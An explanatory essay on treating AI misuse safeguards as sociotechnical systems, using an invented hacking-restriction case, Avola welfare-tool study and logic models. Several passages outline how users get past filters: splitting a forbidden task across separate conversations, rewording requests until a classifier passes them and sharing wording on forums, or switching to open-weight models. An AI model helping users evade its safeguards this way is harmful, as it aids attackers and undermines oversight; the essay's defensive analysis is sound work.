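# Mapping AI safety measures as parts of sociotechnical systems, and the feedback that changes their effects

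## What a safety measure is and why its surroundings matter

An AI safety measure is a rule, technical control or procedure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Companies that offer large AI models to the public use many such measures at once. They train the models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the models produce, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and publish rules for their customers. Each measure works only if software runs it, staff maintain and enforce it, and the people it restricts react roughly as its designers expected.

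A usage policy consists of a provider's published rules on what customers may do with its model, together with the means of enforcing them. An access control restricts who may use a model or one of its capabilities, based on identity, place, age or purpose. In practice the two overlap, because enforcing a usage policy usually ends with the provider closing a customer's account.

Both work best when people can reach the model only through the provider, which depends on how the developer releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, describes a range of options. Some developers keep a model inside the company. Others host it and let people use it through an application, or through an interface that lets customers' own software send requests. At the far end of the range are open-weight models, whose parameters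 (the numbers, or weights, that turn an input into an output) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. After release, the developer cannot recall an open-weight model or monitor its use, and a skilled user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so a person whom a hosted service refuses can often use a slightly older alternative.

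### Blocking requests and preventing harm

Engineers usually judge a filter by its technical performance. They run a set of harmful test requests through it and count the share it blocks. A careful team also counts the harmless requests the filter blocks. These numbers are easy to produce and to compare between versions.

The filter's effect on harm is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that happens with it. Once the filter is running, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, which largely explains why people quote block rates instead.

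The two can differ widely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people a month ask a model for help breaking into computers, that each one who gets help does one unit of damage, and that a filter blocks 90 of them. If all 90 give up, damage falls from 100 units to 10. If 60 of the 90 get equivalent help from an open-weight model, damage is 70. Now suppose the filter also refuses security staff who had been using the model to prevent 40 units of damage from other sources. The total is then 110, which is worse than having no filter. The filter blocks 90% of harmful requests in all three cases. No test of the filter alone could distinguish them, because they differ only in what people do after a refusal and in who else the filter refuses.

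The block rate still matters because a filter's technical performance limits the good it can do directly. A filter that stops five requests in a hundred cannot prevent much harm by blocking, however people respond, though it might deter a few from asking. But technical performance is a poor guide to how much of that potential good the filter achieves in practice.

Even as a technical figure, a block rate measured in a laboratory may not hold up outside it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. One reason is that users can break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. In their example, a person who wants to start a car without its key asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires have to touch. There is little reason for a filter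 that reads each conversation separately to block either question, and a test set of blunt single requests would miss this weakness. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks still get through. They also report that attacks on safeguards had been succeeding less often, though still at a relatively high rate.

They have much less to report about real use. They say a key challenge is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the varied uses people make of these systems, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They write that the impact of safeguards "ultimately depends on the broader sociotechnical and governance context", and that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, partly because developers adopt and implement them unevenly. Their review covers only evidence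 published before December 2025, and the shortage of evidence does not show that safeguards fail. But without that evidence, anyone who presents a block rate as a quantity of harm prevented is making an assumption about how people behave.

### From coal mines to AI

A sociotechnical system is a combination of technology, people, organisations and rules whose interaction produces an outcome that none of them produces alone. The term comes from research on British coal mines, which the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London began studying in 1949. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20%, and men were leaving for the factories. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men in a newly opened seam,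 the Haighmoor, worked in largely self-governing groups and swapped roles and shifts. Their output was high, and absences and accidents were few. In the conventional parts of the same pit, mechanised "longwall" working had broken the job into single tasks under coercive supervision. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, examined how this method affected the groups who worked under it.

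The clearest figures come from a later Tavistock comparison, *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues studied two coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, and each group was paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men shared all the tasks and split a single pay note equally. Adjusted for differences in haulage, output was 78% of estimated potential on the conventional face and 95% on the shared one. Absence rates were 20.0% and 8.2% respectively.

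Much of the difference came from how the men were paid. Cuttermen earned by the yard and had no reason to care if they left coal behind for the next group to dig out. The next group had little reason to complain, because management paid for the extra work. About a quarter of all time on the conventional face went on work that one group had made for another. An engineer who tested the cutting machines would have found nothing to explain the difference. Trist and colleagues cautioned that they had compared only one face of each kind, which was enough to show the direction of the effect but not its size.

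Safety engineers reached a similar position through aerospace. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson adapted ideas that aerospace engineers had pioneered in the 1950s for systems full of software. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on the book, quotes her central claim: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". On this account, accidents usually come from several incidents together and from parts that interact in unintended ways, and rarely from one broken part. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines safety as the absence of losses, including those inflicted on purpose. This breadth matters for AI because a user may harm someone else with a model that works as designed. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson credits the systems approach with a significant fall in accident rates in aviation and other industries, though she is its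 leading advocate.

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has made the most sustained case for applying this tradition to AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, treats an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, and draws seven lessons from Leveson. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. His main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Engineers can reduce bias in its outputs, but officers with biased habits will still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. Engineers may then train the next version on those arrests. Changing the model alone doesn't fix the source of the problem, so Dobbe wants the analysis to include the police force.

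Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, illustrates that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system, used maliciously, can reliably single out a persecuted group. Aircraft fly safely even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe was replying to the first *International AI Safety Report*, of January 2025, whose glossary defined the safety of an AI system in terms of avoiding harmful outputs. He objected that a claim about the safety of software means nothing without the context in which the software operates. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues partly accept his point. Besides the sentence on sociotechnical context, they acknowledge that risks can arise from AI's interaction with the rest of society even where safeguards work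 against narrowly defined harms.

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that safety requirements have to start from a context of use and a general-purpose system has too many. This seems too strong, because in his own aviation example an unreliable component is safe when people design its surroundings with its errors in mind. A provider can't foresee every use of a general model, but it can pick one dangerous use and examine what surrounds it.

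### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company hosts a general-purpose AI model on its own servers and sells access through a chat application and a programming interface. Its usage policy forbids customers from asking the model for help breaking into computers or networks without the owner's permission. Customers may ask how attacks work and use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

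A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories, reads every request and reply and scores how likely each is to breach the policy. The software blocks the reply if the score is high; if it is moderate, the reply goes through and the conversation joins a queue for human reviewers, who can dismiss the case, send a warning or ban the account. A ban closes the account and stops anyone from opening a new one with the same email address or payment card. Engineers use the reviewers' decisions as examples when they next retrain the classifier.

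There is also a verified-access programme for security professionals. Applicants prove who they are and who they work for, and staff then give them an account on which the classifier permits more. A professional with such an account can, for instance, have the model write code that exploits a known flaw, to test whether a client's network is vulnerable to it.

The company needs all these parts because the text of a request is rarely enough to tell whether it is harmful. A penetration tester, whom a system's owner pays to attempt a break-in, may type the same words as a thief. Only the tester has the owner's permission, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone.

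This measure involves three systems. The technical system consists of the model, the classifier, the logs, the account database and the software that connects them. The organisational system consists of the people who write the policy, train the classifier, review conversations, check applications and sell the product, and the managers who set their budgets and targets. The user system consists of ordinary customers, students, security professionals and people with criminal intent. The people whose computers are at risk are outside all three systems. Many of them have never used the model and do not appear in its logs.

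A change in one system can alter the measure while its written rules stay the same. Suppose managers halve the review team to save money. The queue grows, and engineers under pressure to shorten it raise the score a conversation needs to enter it. Reviewers now see fewer attackers, but the written policy hasn't changed and the classifier would perform the same on the same test requests.

### What a map has to answer

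Here, a map is an explicit model of a measure's actors, components and causal links, with the evidence for each link. The people at the invented company already have mental models of their measure, but these models differ. Dobbe describes how such differences arise in any system that people operate, as designers set a procedure and operators depart from it for sensible reasons, such as lack of time or a better understanding of the work. The engineer who designed the review queue may believe that reviewers read whole conversations, while the reviewers may have learned to read only the last few lines. A written map would help them notice and discuss this difference.

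Such a map should show how a measure is meant to work, who can respond to it, and whether those responses in turn change the measure.

With the account ban, the company intends for reviewers to spot an attacker and close the account, so that the attacker loses the model's help and fewer break-ins follow. Every step rests on an assumption, for example that the attacker has no second payment card, and a logic model sets out these steps and assumptions in order. People other than the attacker can also respond to the ban. A security researcher whom reviewers ban by mistake may stop reporting flaws to the company, and reviewers who face a run of angry appeals may become slower to ban anyone. Analysts can use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method for finding hazards, to see who can act on the measure and on what information.

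Some responses to a safety measure lead to changes in the measure itself, which is easy to overlook. If a banned attacker downloads an open-weight model and never comes back, the ban prevents less harm, but the company's classifier and policy stay the same. Suppose instead that an attacker rewords a request until it gets past the classifier, then posts the wording on a forum. Other people copy it, it turns up in the review queue, engineers retrain the classifier to catch it, and forum users start looking for new wording. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect returns to change its own cause. The company needs to know which of these situations it faces before it spends money on a response, because retraining the classifier may hold off the forum users for a while but does nothing about the people who have already left.

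## Choosing the boundary, the actors and the components

Someone has to decide what belongs on the map before drawing any arrows. For example, a banned attacker may switch to an open-weight model or teach a forum how to beat the classifier, and a map that leaves out open-weight models and forums can't show either outcome. People who don't make this decision deliberately adopt the boundary of whatever document they have to hand, such as an engineer's diagram of the software.

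An inventory makes the choice deliberate:

1. State the harm that the measure should reduce.
2. List the measure's components.
3. List who writes the measure, who enforces it, who obeys it, who evades it, who bears its consequences and who can change it.
4. Record each actor's aims, powers and information.
5. Draw the boundary, and write down what it leaves out.

### Harm and components

The wording of the harm affects whether a measure counts as a success. If the company in the invented example sets out to reduce break-ins that people carry out with its own model, an attacker who switches to another model counts as a success. If it sets out to reduce break-ins by any means, the same attacker counts as no change. The narrow wording is easier to measure, and a company worried about lawsuits may have good reason to track it. But the wide wording is better for judging whether the measure makes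 anyone safer, because a break-in harms the computer's owner no matter whose model the attacker used.

*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) offers four "frames" that work well as a checklist for the components. In the example, the algorithmic frame covers the model, the classifier, its training examples and the scores at which the software blocks a reply or queues it. The operational frame covers people working with these tools, such as a reviewer reading a conversation on a screen with buttons to dismiss, warn or ban. The organisational frame covers staffing, sales targets, appeals and the checks on applicants for verified access. The institutional frame covers formal rules, such as the usage policy and the law on computer misuse, and informal ones, such as a habit among reviewers of never banning a large customer.

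The checklist is useful because official documents have gaps. De Troya and colleagues applied their frames to a tender in which the Dutch public employment agency invited suppliers to build software that matches jobseekers with work. The tender covered security and privacy at length, but it set no standard for the quality of the matches, gave jobseekers no way to complain about the software, and did not mention anti-discrimination law. Nobody had built the system yet, so the harms they describe are hypothetical, but one of them could arise with almost any safety measure. Caseworkers who can't tell why the software suggested a match may stop sending feedback, and the developers may then take their silence as a sign that the software works.

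### Actors

One person can hold more than one of the six roles in the third step. A penetration tester who obeys the usage policy for months may evade it in the week a client's deadline falls, if their application for verified access is still pending. Listing roles separately from people helps to catch such changes. A partial inventory for the example might look like this.

| Actor | Roles | Aims | Powers | Information |
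|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy staff | Write | Rules they can defend in public | Reword the policy | Summaries of reviewed cases |
| Classifier engineers | Enforce, change | Few missed attacks, few complaints | Set the scores, retrain | Test results, reviewers' decisions |
| Reviewers | Enforce | Clear the queue | Dismiss, warn, ban | Queued conversations only |
| Managers | Change | Revenue, no scandals | Set budgets and targets | Monthly counts of bans and appeals |
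| Penetration testers | Obey, bear, sometimes evade | Finish the client's test on time | Apply for verified access, complain, leave | That the software blocked a reply, but not why |
| Attackers | Evade | A working break-in at low cost | Reword, open new accounts, switch models | What got through, and tips from forums |
| Owners of targeted computers | Bear | No break-in | Secure their systems, call the police | Rarely that a model played any part |

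People most often leave out the information column, which is the most useful one here. Nobody at the company sees both a blocked request and what the person did next. The attacker knows but has no reason to tell the company. Any belief inside the company about what people do after a refusal is therefore a guess until someone investigates.

Aims, powers and information correspond closely to three of the four issues in critical systems heuristics, a set of questions that Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s for examining where people draw the boundaries of a problem. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2Insights, 2022) lists the four issues as the basis of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. The table omits legitimacy. The company has chosen to tolerate some missed attacks, and the harm falls on computer owners who never agreed to this. An analyst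 should write down what entitles the company to make that choice for them, or record that nobody has asked this question.

### Drawing the boundary

Everything affects everything else to some degree, so the boundary has to follow from the decision the map is for. Suppose the company is considering lowering the score at which the software blocks a reply, so that it blocks more replies. An actor belongs inside the boundary if it could respond to that change in a way that might alter the decision. If something matters but would not respond, such as the criminal law, the analysts leave it outside and record it as a dated assumption. They put anything else, such as the electricity the model uses, on a list of omissions and give a reason for each. Without this list, a later reader can't tell whether the analysts judged something unimportant or forgot it.

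#### An unofficial reseller

Suppose someone buys accounts in bulk, with many payment cards, and sells access to people who don't want to deal with the company directly. If the map leaves out the reseller, each account on it represents one person. Managers who rely on that map see that banned accounts never come back and conclude that bans remove attackers.

If the map includes the reseller, the same records lead to a different conclusion about bans. One account may carry requests from 40 people, most of them harmless. When reviewers close it, the reseller moves everyone to another account it already holds, and the attacker among the 40 may not notice. The company would do better to spend its money on checks when accounts open, or on blocking individual replies, than on more reviewers to close accounts.

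#### A competitor's open-weight model

Including the open-weight model in the map can change whether the company should lower the blocking score at all. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each month a lower score would stop 20 more attackers, who would each have done one unit of damage, but would also block security staff who had been preventing 10 units. On a map without the open-weight model, the change prevents 20 units of damage and allows 10, so the company should make it. If 15 of the 20 attackers can get equivalent help from the open-weight model, the change prevents only 5 units and still allows 10, so the company should leave the score as it is.

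The competitor's model can stay outside the boundary for this decision, because the company can't alter it and the competitor probably won't react to a change in the company's classifier. A dated assumption is enough, for instance that in October 2026 three quarters of refused attackers could do as well elsewhere. The assumption has to be written down, because the decision depends on it and it may be wrong by the following spring.

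#### A clinic that has never heard of the company

A user persuades the model to help with a break-in and steals patient records from a small clinic. The clinic has no account with the company that provides the model and doesn't appear in its logs. The clinic's staff don't know that an AI model was involved, so they don't know to report the theft to the company.

If the map covers only the company and its customers, all the complaints about the classifier come from people it refused, so a sensible manager would conclude that it is too strict and should block less. That conclusion no longer follows once the clinic is on the map, because the people hurt by missed attacks have no way to complain. Adding the clinic also reveals a missing component that the company could build, such as an address where investigators hired by clinics after a break-in could send evidence that the attacker used a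 model.

In the terms of *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique* (Ulrich, 2018), the clinic is outside the "primary system of concern" but inside the "context of application". This context covers all the effects that a professional's proposal may impose on third parties, including those whose concerns the primary system doesn't represent.

### Why people draw boundaries too tightly

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this habit, called abstraction, misleads engineers who want their software to serve a social goal. The paper describes five "traps" in work on fairness in machine learning, and its main example is software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

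The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which the social goal has to hold. For example, a vendor may guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below a set figure if a court uses certain score thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, so the guarantee may be worthless for the decisions they actually make. An engineer in the hacking example makes the same mistake by vouching for the classifier while ignoring how reviewers handle the queue.

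Engineers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool into a setting with different social conditions. The company would do this if it applied its chat-tuned classifier unchanged to the programming interface, where a customer's software may send a request in fragments. Engineers fall into the formalism trap when they use a mathematical definition for an idea that people settle through procedure, context and argument. A tester's permission to attack a network is one such idea, and a score is at best weak evidence that the tester has it.

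The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may not be technical. The company might prevent more break-ins by paying someone to warn the owners of vulnerable computers than by improving its classifier. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf similarly argue that policymakers should ask what problem a technology can actually solve and stop using AI where it does not demonstrably work.

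#### The ripple effect trap

The ripple effect trap matters most for safety measures. Selbst and colleagues define it as a failure to understand how adding a technology to a social system changes the system's existing behaviour and values. A judge who sees a risk score may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or may resist it as a private company's intrusion into the court. Judges' responses may also change as the scores become familiar, and can differ between courthouses.

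They draw on older research to describe the forms these effects take. One is "reinforcement politics", in which groups use a new technology to defend or extend their position. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. At the invented company, the sales team might argue that verified access should come free with every large contract, which would take the power to decide who qualifies away from the security staff.

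Another is "reactivity", in which people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. A questionnaire behind one American risk score asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess the purpose may lie, and a tool built on honest answers then gives wrong scores. Applicants for verified access would likewise learn which job descriptions get approved.

Values can also shift. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score that predicts dangerousness serves only incapacitation, and putting a number on that purpose may lead people to neglect the others. At the company, the monthly count of bans could become a target in itself. New groups may also take over a tool. Selbst and colleagues imagine a town that adopts risk scores to reduce its jail population, then elects a government that uses the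 scores to keep people in jail.

They advise taking the traps in reverse order, asking first whether a technical remedy is appropriate, and running pilot studies and "what if" scenarios before full use. They also suggest that the boundary include at least one technical and one social element. That minimum is too low, because a map with the classifier, the reviewers and the managers would meet it and still leave out the reseller, the open-weight model and the clinic. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, complain that the five traps lack empirical grounding. The list is best used as prompts for finding missing actors, since it doesn't show how often each trap occurs or how much damage it does.

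### The Avola study

Empirical tests of this kind of mapping are rare. The most relevant is *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study of welfare software conducted with a municipality given the pseudonym De Gemeente. The municipality's caseworkers use a tool called Avola, developed by the independent contractor Bizzomate, when deciding whether residents qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote to match the law, rather than learning from data. Legal experts check the rules, and the caseworker has the final say.

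De Gemeente publishes an online algorithm register, which lists 18 algorithms in operation and 2 retired. The entry for Avola covers its data sources, the relevant laws, the caseworker's discretion, the complaints procedure and the public's right to request documents. It also records that the municipality had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and on fundamental rights, but it gives only a "yes" for each assessment and omits the findings.

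De Troya and colleagues wanted to know how much of the real system outsiders could reconstruct from this entry, and what people in different positions could add. They recruited eight participants: four municipal staff, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, and one person each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. In the Netherlands, a municipal ombudsman can investigate the municipality and mediates between it and residents.

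After interviews with the municipal staff and a preliminary workshop with the outsiders, De Troya and colleagues held two three-hour mapping workshops, one for each group. Six of the eight people attended. Each received a large printed draft map, based mostly on the register, and 11 written questions, such as what was missing and where they would place themselves. The participants annotated the map alone for 40 minutes and then with others for 40 more. De Troya and colleagues merged the six maps into one and used it for a hazard analysis with Leveson's STPA. They did the rest of that analysis themselves because the method is complex.

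Participants' additions to the map depended heavily on their roles. Municipal staff added the political hierarchy, explaining that the aldermen commission both Avola and the register and rely on staff reports when they approve a system. The two civil society participants added complaints routes through the data protection authority, the civil courts and the ombudsman. They also asked whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's researchers added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that residents might turn to. One of them said the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and the other thought the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power".

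The analysis produced four hypothetical chains of events:

- **The caseworker.** A check against government records fails because the data are out of date, a possibility that an ombudsman's researcher had raised. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", misses the error and refuses benefits to someone who is entitled to them. The register presents the caseworker's judgement as a safeguard, but one civil society participant noted that it can't convey the conditions of the job. Caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to justify in writing any decision to overrule the tool.
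- **Complaints.** The resident complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If staff treat complaints one at a time and nobody adds them up, a repeated fault in the rules stays hidden and the contractor never receives a request to fix it.
- **The ombudsman.** The resident turns to the ombudsman, who asks how Avola's makers turned the law into rules. The fundamental rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them, so the ombudsman may have no good answer to give.
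- **The courts.** Campaigners consider a lawsuit but need evidence of error. Asked for Avola's error measures, the municipality had written that errors occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

None of these things is known to have happened. De Troya and colleagues read the rights assessment and found no evidence of violations in it. They conclude that the register alone would not have made the four scenarios evident, which seems right, but their design can't separate what the workshops contributed from what the documents did. The scenarios about complaints, the ombudsman and the courts all rely on the assessment, which is not in the register, so an expert with the same papers and no workshop might have found much of this. The participants' own contribution is clearest in the points about stale records, extra complaints routes and doubts about the caseworker's freedom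 to disagree. Each kind of outside organisation was represented by only one or two people, so the differences between groups are at most suggestive.

The study included no system developers, because it was mainly about the register, and no residents who had applied for benefits. Both absences affect the findings. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that Bizzomate may test Avola rigorously even though the assessment doesn't mention it. A developer could have told them in one conversation whether some of the checks that seem to be missing are actually done. A resident could have described what happens after a complaint. The ombudsman's researchers and the campaigners spoke partly on residents' behalf, but they know the people who seek help and may never meet those who give up after a refusal.

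### Who should draw the map

Experts do most safety engineering, consulting the designers, operators and managers who know the system in detail. There are good reasons to work this way. The methods take training, which is why the participants in the Avola study did only the mapping, and outsiders may lack the documents they need. For a security measure such as the hacking restrictions, a complete map that included the scores that trigger a block would also help attackers.

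One reason to involve the people a system affects in mapping it is that they notice things its designers don't, and an expert working alone has no reliable way to find out what is missing. Many also believe that people should have a say in a system used to decide their affairs. De Troya and colleagues favour a middle course, in which ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners take part because they know both the affected people and the institutions. De Troya's team also found the mapping useful beyond the hazard analysis, because participants' questions led the experts to re-examine their own assumptions. The ombudsman's researchers were less convinced, and saw the map as a poor way to understand what had happened to a person.

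Benjamin (2025), in *Centring the Margins*, argues that the layout of a map is a political choice, and that maps of AI systems should show power. Benjamin's maps put the people a system affects most at the centre. Around them are the technical objects, then the people whose labour keeps the system going, and on the outer ring the organisations and ideas with the most influence. Arrows show the direction of power, whereas an engineer's would show the flow of data. On a map of police facial recognition, for instance, the arrow runs from the cameras to the public, although the images travel the other way. Benjamin also includes gaps in knowledge as items on the map. A map of the fraud software at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a node labelled "unknown" for the groups the software treats unfairly, because the department had redacted that part of its reply to a request for information.

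Benjamin rejects completeness as a goal and says mappers should set a map's boundaries consciously, according to their purpose. Benjamin acknowledges that the method has limitations. A map may be "more holes than points" if too much is secret, and unreadable if it includes too much. It also won't show a company how large an effect is, or whether changing something would help. And putting affected people at the centre of a map doesn't mean consulting them. Benjamin built the three published examples from public records, press reports and academic work, partly to avoid extracting more data from marginalised groups.

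Benjamin's layout would still improve the invented company's map. An engineer's diagram would put the classifier in the middle and the clinic at the edge, if it included the clinic at all. Putting the clinic at the centre makes it easy to see that no arrow runs from it to anyone who could change the measure.

The company could have its engineers and reviewers draft the list of components, then ask penetration testers and investigators who work for break-in victims to annotate a version without the sensitive scores. Where the two groups disagree, it should keep both versions until someone checks, since merging them can hide the disagreement. Attackers are the only group it can't usefully invite, so it will have to map their part from forum posts and from testers it pays to attack the measure, and it should mark those links as the least certain.

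## Logic models of how a measure is meant to work

After listing its actors and components, the company can write down how it expects them to reduce break-ins. A logic model sets this out as a chain from a measure's resources and activities to its outputs, outcomes and final effect, with the assumptions at each step. Charities and public agencies have long used logic models to plan and evaluate programmes like job training and youth work.

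The usual vocabulary comes from the *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), which the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, an American grant-maker, wrote for the groups it funds. Inputs are the people, money and other resources a programme has. Activities are what its staff do with them. Outputs are the direct products of that work, such as classes taught. Outcomes are changes in the participants' behaviour, knowledge or circumstances, and impact is the deeper change in a community or system, intended or not. People read the chain as a series of if-then statements. If the money arrives, staff can teach the classes; if they teach them, participants should learn something. The Foundation expected early outcomes within three years and impact after seven to ten. An AI company needs a shorter timetable, because it may replace its model within months.

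Outputs and outcomes are easy to confuse. The Kansas Children's Cabinet's *Using a Logic Model* (2021) gives a quick test: an output is usually a quantity, and an outcome is usually a change.

### Why each step should follow

A simple logic model lists what should happen and in what order, while a theory of change also explains why each step should lead to the next. Evaluators often use the two terms loosely, and many logic models include some of that reasoning.

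The American evaluation researcher Carol Weiss argued from 1972 onwards that every social programme rests on a theory of how and why it will work, even if nobody has stated it. *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* analyses a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. Its sponsors assume that they are unemployed because they lack skills and work habits. If the real cause is a shortage of jobs, good training won't help much. Even if the sponsors are right, Weiss counted 15 small steps between offering a course and a young person keeping a job. Young people have to hear about the course, sign up and attend. Trainers have to teach well, and employers have to be hiring. Trainees drop out at many of these steps, which Weiss thought helped to explain why even the best schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10%.

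Weiss later separated a programme's implementation theory from its programme theory. As *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* explains, staff can carry out a programme correctly and get good results for reasons its designers never considered. Suppose break-ins fall after the company introduces its restrictions because the warning letters frighten casual users, while determined attackers get past the classifier as before. Managers who credit the classifier may cut the letters to pay for a better one.

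### A logic model of the hacking restrictions

The table shows one version of the company's logic model. The third column gives the theory of change, since it lists the assumptions that, if false, mean a step might not produce the next.

| Step | What the company expects | Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Engineers, reviewers, training examples and a budget | Managers add reviewers as traffic grows | Reviewer hours per 1,000 queued conversations |
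| Activities | Software scores every request and reply; staff review the queue and check applicants | Reviewers read enough of a conversation to judge it | How often a second reviewer agrees with the first |
| Outputs | Blocked replies, bans, verified accounts | Most blocks and bans fall on misuse | Share of correct blocks in a random sample |
| Outcome: attackers' access | Attackers don't get the model's help | Evasion takes more effort than attackers will spend | Hours a paid tester needs to get past the restrictions |
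| Outcome: attackers' behaviour | Attackers attempt fewer break-ins | They can't get equivalent help elsewhere | Share of blocked tasks that testers can finish with an open-weight model |
| Outcome: defenders' work | Security professionals keep finding and fixing flaws | Verified access arrives before their deadlines | Days from application to decision |
| Impact | Fewer break-ins than without the restrictions | The model's help was what attackers lacked | Break-ins per month, against an estimate of what would have happened otherwise |

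The company can take four of the seven indicators from its own records. It has to pay or persuade someone to collect the other three, which cover what attackers do and whether anyone is safer. A company short of time will be tempted to collect indicators only as far as the outputs.

### Why the number of blocks is a poor measure

Suppose the model receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are misuse. The classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. It blocks 900 misuse requests and lets 100 through, and it also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Of its 5,895 blocks, 900 are correct, or about 15%.

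Most of the blocks are wrong, even though both error rates look respectable, because legitimate requests outnumber misuse by 999 to 1. Wrongly blocking 0.5% of the legitimate requests therefore produces more blocks than catching most of the misuse. For half of the blocks to be correct, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrongful blocks from 0.5% to about 0.09% without missing any more misuse.

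If the company announced that it blocks almost 6,000 dangerous requests a day, it would therefore overstate its success more than sixfold. Changes in the count are no more reliable as a guide to its success.

| Situation | Blocks a day | Misuse requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,895 | 100 |
| Misuse falls by half | About 5,448 | 50 |
| Attackers learn new wording and the classifier catches only 45% | 5,445 | 550 |
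| Engineers halve the rate of wrongful blocks | About 3,398 | 100 |
| The rate of wrongful blocks doubles | 10,890 | 100 |

The count falls by about 8% when misuse halves. It falls by almost exactly as much when attackers learn to evade the classifier, even though more than five times as many of their requests then succeed. The count is highest when the classifier is worst for legitimate users.

The share of blocks that are correct is a better indicator, and reviewers can estimate it from a few hundred cases. But it leaves out misuse that the classifier misses. At the starting point, 100 misuse requests are among the 994,105 that the classifier lets through, so reviewers would need to read about 10,000 to find one. This is why the table relies on paid testers to measure evasion.

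Australia has provided a public example of the same confusion, with an access control unrelated to AI models. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The government said the law "is working" and cited the number of accounts as evidence in the Prime Minister of Australia's *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*, a media release about the law's first days. The communications minister added that "every account deactivated could mean one extra young person with more free time". Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out in SBS News' *'Huge achievement': Labor hails wave of under-16 social media account deletions, restrictions* that some children had accounts on several platforms.

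Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is surveying more than 4,000 children and families over two years, and its early results show a more modest effect. Three months after the law took effect, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who used a platform, with or without an account, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of those who had accounts beforehand had kept them or opened new ones. The 4.7 million removals are an output, while these survey figures are early outcomes. eSafety considers it too early to say whether the children are any safer or happier.

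### The nearest published models for AI

No AI company appears to have published a logic model or theory of change for a safeguard it has deployed. A short search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found none, though companies may keep such documents private. Theories of change have been published for other measures. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explains how outside audits could make advanced systems safer. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) identifies four theories of change for documents that describe AI systems and their data, such as informing the people who later use them. It finds little direct evidence that documentation improves governance.

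The closest match is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose defences resemble those in the hacking example, with classifiers, bans and identity checks. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a red team to get past the safeguards and have the model fulfil these requests, and records how many each member gets fulfilled in a given number of hours. Constant bans would disrupt this test, so a second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's scores.

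The developer compares these hours with an estimate of how long a novice attacker would persist to estimate the risk with safeguards in place, then subtracts the risk that would exist if the assistant had never been released. In the terms of a logic model, the safeguards work by making misuse take more time than people will spend on it. The indicator is hours of effort, which gives far more information about attackers than a count of blocks.

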